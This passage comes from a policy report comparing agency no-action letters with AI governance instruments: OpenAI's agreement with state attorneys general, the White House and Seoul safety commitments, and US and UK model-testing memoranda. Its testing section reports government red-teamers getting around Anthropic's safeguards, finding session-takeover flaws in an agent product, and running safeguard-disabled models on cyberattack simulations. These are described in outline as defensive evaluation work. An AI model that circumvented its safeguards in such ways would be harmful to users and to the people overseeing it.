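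The Fifth Circuit read its own *Clarke* decision narrowly when it dismissed the Kroger case in 2024. The majority held that the dispute was over, because Kroger had included the proposal after all and fewer than 2% of votes had supported it. It added that it could not have reviewed the letter anyway, because the securities statute covers only "orders" and the SEC's rules do not contain the words "may rely". The court did not publish the opinion as precedent, and Jones thought it contradicted *Clarke*. If other courts adopt the distinction, an agency could avoid lawsuits by leaving "may rely" out of its rules, even though those words make its letters valuable.

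According to PredictIt (2025), a district court entered final judgment in its favor in July 2025, and the CFTC amended its no-action letter so that a group of American academics could take over the market. Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reported in September that the CFTC had also granted formal licenses to the company that operates PredictIt. Those applications had been pending since late 2021, which helps explain why a new business would prefer a no-action letter.

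### The SEC staff stop answering

Nobody has a right to a no-action letter, and agencies can stop sending them. On November 17, 2025, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would not give its views on most requests to exclude shareholder proposals in the season ending September 30, 2026. A company could still get a letter by declaring without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out. The staff would then reply that they did not object, based only on that declaration, so shareholders could not tell from the letter whether the company was right.

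Shareholders filed at least five lawsuits against companies between February 17 and March 3, 2026, and three had settled by mid-April. AT&T and PepsiCo agreed to include the proposals, and PepsiCo did so one day after the shareholder sued. Axon, which makes police equipment, agreed to disclose its policies on political spending, and in return the foundation that had sued promised not to submit similar proposals for five years. Solorzano and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, note that many other companies included proposals voluntarily because they were unsure of their legal position. They suspect the staff's withdrawal put more weak proposals on ballots.

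In March 2026 two investor groups, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and As You Sow, sued the SEC. They argued that the November announcement was a legislative rule, which would require notice and comment, because it relieved companies of the burden of justifying an exclusion and took away shareholders' right to respond. Unlike Kixmiller's challenge to one letter, their suit challenges a general policy for a whole proxy season. The case was still pending in April.

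In August the staff went further. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) immediately ended all responses to these requests, including the letters based on a company's own declaration. The staff wanted to spend their time reviewing companies' filings, some of which the law requires them to review, and pointed out that the SEC had long said it need not reply. In September the commissioners proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. Because this meant repealing a regulation, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) invited public comments for 60 days, whereas the staff had ended their decades-old practice without inviting any.

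### Two attorneys general review OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control and capped its investors' profits. In 2024 news emerged that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee.

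State attorneys general have a say in such plans because they protect charities' assets and purposes. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. California had an interest because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

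A campaign called Not For Private Gain wrote to both offices in April 2025 about the proposed restructuring. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision Jennings says she and Bonta prompted. Not For Private Gain (2025) said this might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had made too few details public to judge. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked them to reject a later version of the plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

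In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition from a group of nonprofits. It maintained that it had met its legal obligations and would continue to, and that many of the petition's arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, by a freelance journalist, interpreted the letter as a sign that OpenAI most feared anything that might slow its fundraising.

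Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025. Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. The Delaware review had taken more than a year, but OpenAI gave notice of the final transaction only two weeks before the memorandum. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and the caps on investors' profits ended.

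### The conditions

Bonta's office published the whole signed memorandum, and Jennings listed Delaware's conditions in the announcement. The two states' conditions largely overlap. The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them, and the company has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, the directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

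The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings but not serve as a company director. Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director also had to have no seat on the company's board.

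The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the state further oversight. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, weaker rights for its special class of shares, or a headquarters outside California. The Attorney General may hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company officials must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

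Some of the terms are looser than they first appear. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds the special shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The committee's power over the company depends on a contract between the company and the nonprofit, which OpenAI must send to Bonta but does not have to publish. OpenAI also promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which would be a hard promise to break because it sets no standard. Other terms concern the state's economy, such as OpenAI's agreement to keep both headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. A local headquarters may also make OpenAI easier for California to supervise.

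### Who can enforce them

Most memoranda of understanding have no legal force, but this one resembles a contract. The signatories state that they have authority to bind their organizations, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy if OpenAI broke a promise. Bonta also reserved all other legal rights, which would include the powers California law gives the attorney general over charities.

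Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, so a customer, an employee or a rival nonprofit probably could not sue on it and would have to persuade Bonta to act. If Bonta declined, judges would probably be reluctant to interfere, for much the same reasons that Easterbrook gave about the SEC. Anyone who thought OpenAI had broken its commitments to Delaware would face the same difficulty.

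Critics doubted that the conditions would change much. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw several ways the for-profit company could end up making the decisions. The attorneys general answered by promising to supervise. Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said Delaware's lawyers were "not shy to go into the courtroom".

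Not For Private Gain, which collected those two statements, argued that how OpenAI carried out the deal mattered more than the legal outcome, and proposed five signs to watch for over the following year. Outsiders can easily check some of the conditions by reading the annual report and comparing the directors of the two boards, which had until late October 2026 to separate. It is much harder to learn whether the safety committee has ever stopped or delayed a release against the company's wishes. Bonta's office could ask about this at its quarterly meetings, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the discussions.

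### How the clearances compare with SEC letters

Outsiders can read the terms of both SEC no-action letters and OpenAI's memorandum, but the SEC letters let them see more of how officials reached a decision. The requester's account of the facts accompanies the staff's reply, so a rival or shareholder can check it for omissions. OpenAI also gave the attorneys general documents and information, and California's promise not to object depends on their accuracy, but the memorandum does not reproduce them.

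The SEC staff has issued enough no-action letters that the National Center could compare similar cases and accuse the staff of inconsistency. OpenAI's restructuring has few obvious parallels, and the memorandum provides that its terms do not settle the parties' rights in any other transaction. Another AI developer with a nonprofit parent could study the conditions to learn what attorneys general care about, but could not demand the same treatment.

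Neither procedure obliges officials to give full reasons. Jennings said she aimed to put safety ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control and treat it fairly, but the announcement contains no valuation and does not explain why 26% was fair. The California memorandum lists the deal's financial fairness among the things Bonta relied on in not objecting, but shows no calculation. Critics who thought the public was losing a charity's assets therefore could not check whether the deal was fair, which was a central question for them. ACUS's critic might reply that a detailed public explanation would have made the attorneys general more cautious and the talks longer. That argument is weaker here than for thousands of routine letters, since Delaware had spent a year on a single company.

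OpenAI has better protection against a sudden reversal than PredictIt had. The CFTC staff claimed the right to withdraw PredictIt's letter at any time, and PredictIt's supporters needed a contested reading of the words "may rely" to stop them. Bonta cannot cancel OpenAI's memorandum on his own. The promise not to object has exceptions, such as if OpenAI withheld a material fact or if its business changed so much that the information it gave needed updating. Because OpenAI's business changes quickly, the parties might disagree about how long the second exception lasts. Reversing the restructuring would also disrupt investors who now hold shares in the new company, so a dissatisfied attorney general would more likely ask a court to enforce the conditions.

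## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

OpenAI and California agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes over their memorandum. The AI companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 did not agree on a court to settle disputes or a penalty for breaking those promises. But because the promises were public, researchers and campaigners have been able to compare them with what the companies did.

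### Eight promises to the White House

On July 21, 2023, President Biden met executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House announced that their companies had made eight voluntary commitments. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) describes a private meeting with seven guests, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the presidents of OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials had consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India and Israel, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

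It is unclear how long the negotiations took. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) noted that the announcement came two months after the White House had set out new plans for responsible AI. A second round of commitments followed less than eight weeks later, on September 12. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients hosted Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI that day. Apple joined in July 2024.

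Four of the promises concern safety and security. The companies would have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and would "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and governments. They would also protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four are meant to earn public trust. The companies would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

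The July promises applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had released, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, presumably because few of the new signatories would ever overtake OpenAI. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. A report on the public radio station WYSU (2023) described the promises as a "bridge" to government action.

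### Thresholds and frameworks at Seoul

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session of world leaders that day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* described the commitments as building on the first such summit, held at Bletchley Park six months earlier, so drafting probably took less than six months. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

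AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policies, reproduces the text of the Seoul commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced. The company would then check whether its models had crossed them and explain how it would keep the risks below them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

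On paper, the Seoul promise to stop goes much further than the White House pledges, which contain no such promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too much that is commercially sensitive. Companies may also change their approaches to the eight numbered commitments if they explain the change publicly. The promise to stop is in the fourth of these, so on a literal reading a company can revise even that.

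Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". When Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department began its reply by saying that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

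### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the eight promises. For the promise to study risks to society, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

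A company earned a point if the researchers found that it had published evidence of meeting the indicator by December 31, 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere about 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored about 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13.3%.

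Scores also varied widely between promises:

| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
| Rewards for outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% | 3 |
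| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row, and the difference exactly matches giving Palantir either no points or all three. That would also explain why Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text and 47% in one of the charts. Security is the weakest area either way.

The top score in the table is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points even though they had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. The low score for security may understate how well companies protect their models, since describing defenses in detail could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three points, at least one company had published enough to earn it.

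The same problem affects the whole study, because public reporting was the only promise that required companies to publish anything. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Another company could have briefed officials privately and received no point. The scores therefore measure the compliance that outsiders can confirm, and real compliance may be higher.

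It may also be lower, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Because every indicator counts equally, the seven on public reporting count for more than twice as much in a company's total as the three on red-teaming.

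The study cannot show that the pledges changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

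### Frameworks since Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because it is clear whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the February 2025 deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025.

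*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research nonprofit METR, showed 12 published frameworks in December 2025 and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that vague wording made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. One remedy is to pay an outsider to check. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati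 company G42 had promised to do this, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version on February 24, 2026. An executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on regular risk reports and external reviews of those reports.

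The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is more critical. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its panel of seven experts complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise depends on how one reads the clause that lets companies revise their approach. Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, as the clause requires. But if the clause also covers the promise to stop, a company can release itself from that promise by publishing an explanation.

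In its July 2026 index, the institute still called on Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full frameworks, 17 months after the deadline. It also noted that five American developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Some of the recent progress may therefore be due to laws that require frameworks, including those of several US states, rather than to the Seoul promise.

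### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Within days it offered the model to all its free users. According to TIME, a Google executive said on April 3 that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model was ready for full production.

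Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google did not answer when journalists asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was one of them.

On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, lists 63 signatories from both Houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories argued that a model is deployed once anyone can use it, whatever its label, and asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports, and disclose which outside testers examined each model and when.

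Google told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK institute and others. It now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. It also said it had given the model to the UK institute, but only after the public release.

The letter relies mainly on the eighth Seoul commitment, under which companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess their models' risks. Google did not give that explanation for five months, and then gave it to a magazine. But the commitment has no deadline, and a company could read it as requiring a general account of its methods instead of a list of testers for each model. The first commitment requires a risk assessment before deployment, which Google says it carried out, but asks companies to consider outside evaluations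 only "as appropriate". PauseAI's own background paper, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, accuses Google of breaking only "the spirit" of the first commitment. Google's conduct fits poorly with the purpose of the commitments, but someone reading them literally could conclude that it complied.

Google might have found it harder to defend itself under the White House pledge. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) cites a policy adviser who said that companies had first promised safety reports in 2023. The July 2023 pledge covered models more powerful than the industry's best, and Google was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". By contrast, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that year on the ground that it was "not a frontier model".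 But the 2023 pledge, too, set no clear deadline for reports.

In July a member of Parliament had already asked the British government what assessment it had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and was in discussions with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark did not say whether Google had complied or mention any consequence if it had not.

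The complaint may still have had some effect. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named the same three companies among the outside testers of its models, including Gemini 3, when it announced a wider partnership with the UK institute. Nolan and TIME also described late or thin reports from Meta, OpenAI and xAI. PauseAI's director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

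### Who can enforce a public promise

Courts have little basis for enforcing these pledges. The administrative law cases about guidance all concerned something an agency had done, whereas the complaint here is that a company did too little. The companies signed no contract with the host governments, and users who relied on the pledges have no agreement to sue on either. The same problem could arise under later pledges, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

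One possible answer in the United States is consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

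The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Many of them had no general legal duty to publish a policy, but once they published one, customers could rely on it. The agency also pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor, a program in which American businesses voluntarily promised to protect personal data from Europe. On this theory, a developer that publicly promises to report its models' dangers and then keeps quiet about them has also misled its customers.

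Safe Harbor is the closest parallel, but it had safeguards that the AI pledges lack. Its members certified their compliance to the Commerce Department every year, whereas the AI companies made their promises once and certified nothing afterwards. Safe Harbor also relied on the FTC for enforcement.

Vague wording is a serious obstacle to enforcement. To prove that a company broke a promise to "work toward" sharing information, the FTC would need to show what a reasonable consumer thought it meant. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, even though they had studied the pledges closely, and a defense lawyer could cite that figure as evidence that the wording is ambiguous.

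The company could also argue that it was speaking to governments, and that few people choose a chatbot because of a pledge made in Seoul. The FTC could partly answer this because it presumes that express claims are material and pays particular attention to claims about safety. It would have more trouble with a company that openly abandons its pledge, because Section 5 prohibits deception and a developer that announces it will no longer pause is being truthful about its plans.

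The theory works better for statements about the present. If a company declares that it is meeting its commitments, the FTC can demand internal documents and check whether that was true. Salesforce made such a claim when it cited its rewards for reporting security flaws as evidence that it was keeping its White House pledge. Wang and colleagues found nothing to show that the program covered its AI systems, but that falls well short of proving the claim false.

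Even a successful case might achieve little at first, because a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The order could make a loose promise binding, but only for that company. Section 5 gives private individuals no right to sue, so a customer could only complain to the FTC, which chooses its own cases. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and some states also let consumers sue, but a consumer who must show a financial loss would struggle if the chatbot was free.

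It is unclear whether the FTC has ever tried this deception theory on the White House or Seoul pledges, because it normally keeps its investigations confidential and could have opened and closed one without the public knowing. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance. Under the deception theory, that may not be quite true legally, but a company deciding whether to delay a safety report would have had little reason to fear enforcement.

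## Model-testing memoranda in the United States and Britain

In the White House pledges, companies agreed to let outside experts test their models, but they did not promise to hand the models to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic went further on August 29, 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. Three more companies have since signed with the institute's successor, CAISI, and Britain has made its own arrangements. Officials can now examine models before companies release them, but the public learns little about what they find.

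### From two companies to five

The 2024 memoranda also covered joint research on measuring what models can do and reducing the risks. NIST announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The government set up the institute after President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, so the talks took at most ten months. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

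President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the memoranda remained in place. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June, and the center later renegotiated both agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on May 5, 2026, attributed the new terms to Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan but did not describe those terms. The plan came out in July 2025, so the parties probably settled the new terms between then and May 2026.

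The May announcement also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight, including clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A company that expected compulsory clearance had a reason to sign a milder agreement, though no public evidence shows that this influenced the three.

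The center's leadership has been less stable than its agreements. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days as director in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

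### What the testers get

Besides early access, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests. Tests with safeguards on measure how well the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got around them.

CAISI (2026) and the British institute used such versions in July 2026, when they compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading US models whose safeguards they had disabled. With the safeguards on, refusals could have made the US models look weaker than they were. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the strongest US models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17. In a second test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest US models gained full control in 20 cases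 on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. Classified testing should let a weapons specialist, for example, ask a model questions that would reveal secrets if asked in an ordinary laboratory.

### What testing has changed

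The best-documented results date from 2025. That September, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements because of work by CAISI and the British institute. In one case, according to CyberScoop, government testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that was so serious that the company restructured the whole system instead of patching it. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The weaknesses could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

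These cases partly answer experts who, as CyberScoop reported, questioned whether both governments and the companies were giving technical safeguards a lower priority. But both cases concern repairs to safeguards and products, and neither shows that a company delayed or canceled a release.

In 2026 the government influenced a release when OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to vetted partners. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 debuted on July 9, according to Forlini. Google also gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. It is unclear whether test results led to the limits on OpenAI's models, or whether any of this testing took place under the memoranda.

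### How many results are public

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. Only two clearly led to a full public report on an American model. Both were joint tests with the British institute. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November 2024, and the report on OpenAI's o1 came out a month later.

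The center has published at least six reports on Chinese models, covering a group of DeepSeek models in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's list of the center's news leaves out the Kimi K2 report and may leave out others. The six reports probably do not count toward the 40, because the center needs no agreement to test a model whose developer has published its weights. Even if all eight reports counted, the public would have seen results from less than a fifth of the evaluations.

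In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) summarizes the original Wall Street Journal account. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models published since the reported order, as well as draft guidance open for comment until February 2027, so ABC News's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The order seems to have affected mainly American models, and the center had apparently published no full report on an American model for about 18 months.

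The government also took down the Commerce Department's page about the May announcement within a week, and the link later led to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). NIST had also emailed the announcement, so its wording remained available.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt in a June 26 letter to the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted that some findings must stay secret and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". The center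 has continued to publish reports like the DeepSeek work, which was his main example.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said President Trump would ensure continued US leadership.

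### Has anyone asked for the memoranda?

Neither NIST nor the five companies appear to have published the text of any US memorandum. Outsiders therefore do not know how many days testers get, whether a company can veto a report, or how either side can leave.

The information requests that have become public were for records other than the memoranda. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between the institute's staff and members of its consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". In August 2026 Protect Democracy asked four other offices for records on programs under Executive Order 14409, such as its voluntary 30-day review window. Many requests never become public, so someone may have asked for the memoranda. But there is no known refusal, and so no court ruling on whether NIST could withhold them.

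If someone did ask, NIST would probably consider Exemption 4, which covers business secrets and which the Supreme Court broadened in a 2019 case about food stamps. The dispute began in 2011, when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country received in food stamps. The department refused to release figures for individual stores. Under the test that most courts used then, information that the government required from a business was confidential only if its release would probably cause the owner substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. A trial judge found that the harm to grocers would not be substantial. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, did.

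The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the statute does not mention competitive harm and that "confidential" ordinarily means private or secret. The Court left open whether private information could count as confidential if the government had not promised to keep it private. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

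An unreleased model would easily qualify for withholding, because developers keep such models secret and a memorandum can supply the assurance of privacy. The same is true of technical documents that a company hands over. Test results are harder to withhold because CAISI's staff produce them instead of obtaining them from the company, though NIST could still withhold any part that would reveal a company's secrets. The memoranda themselves may be the hardest to withhold, since officials helped write them.

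A requester could also invoke a 2016 amendment that lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) cites this rule. In a 2022 case about drug trials, a federal appeals court in New York held that under Exemption 4 the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. On that view, the amendment restores part of the test the Supreme Court had rejected.

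A cooperative research and development agreement could give CAISI stronger protection, because federal law lets an agency keep certain results of work done under such an agreement confidential for up to five years. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. NIST's announcements of the model-testing memoranda do not mention an agreement of this kind.

### What follows a breach

If the memoranda are as informal as Jackson reported, a developer that released a model without showing it to CAISI would break a promise but probably not the law. Officials could complain publicly, end the cooperation or turn to other powers, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic. Outsiders would struggle to notice the breach because CAISI does not publish a list of the models it has tested.

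A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, regardless of the terms of any memorandum.

A customer or rival who thought the testing was too lax would have little to challenge in court, because an agreement that a company can ignore without penalty probably does not count as final agency action under *Bennett v. Spear*. An unpublished agreement might contain more binding terms, but a challenger would first have to obtain the text.

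### Britain's published memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the AI Security Institute, has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's budget is about eight times the $10 million a year allocated to its American counterpart, CAISI.

The published texts contain few details about testing. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. OpenAI's terms are looser. According to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information.

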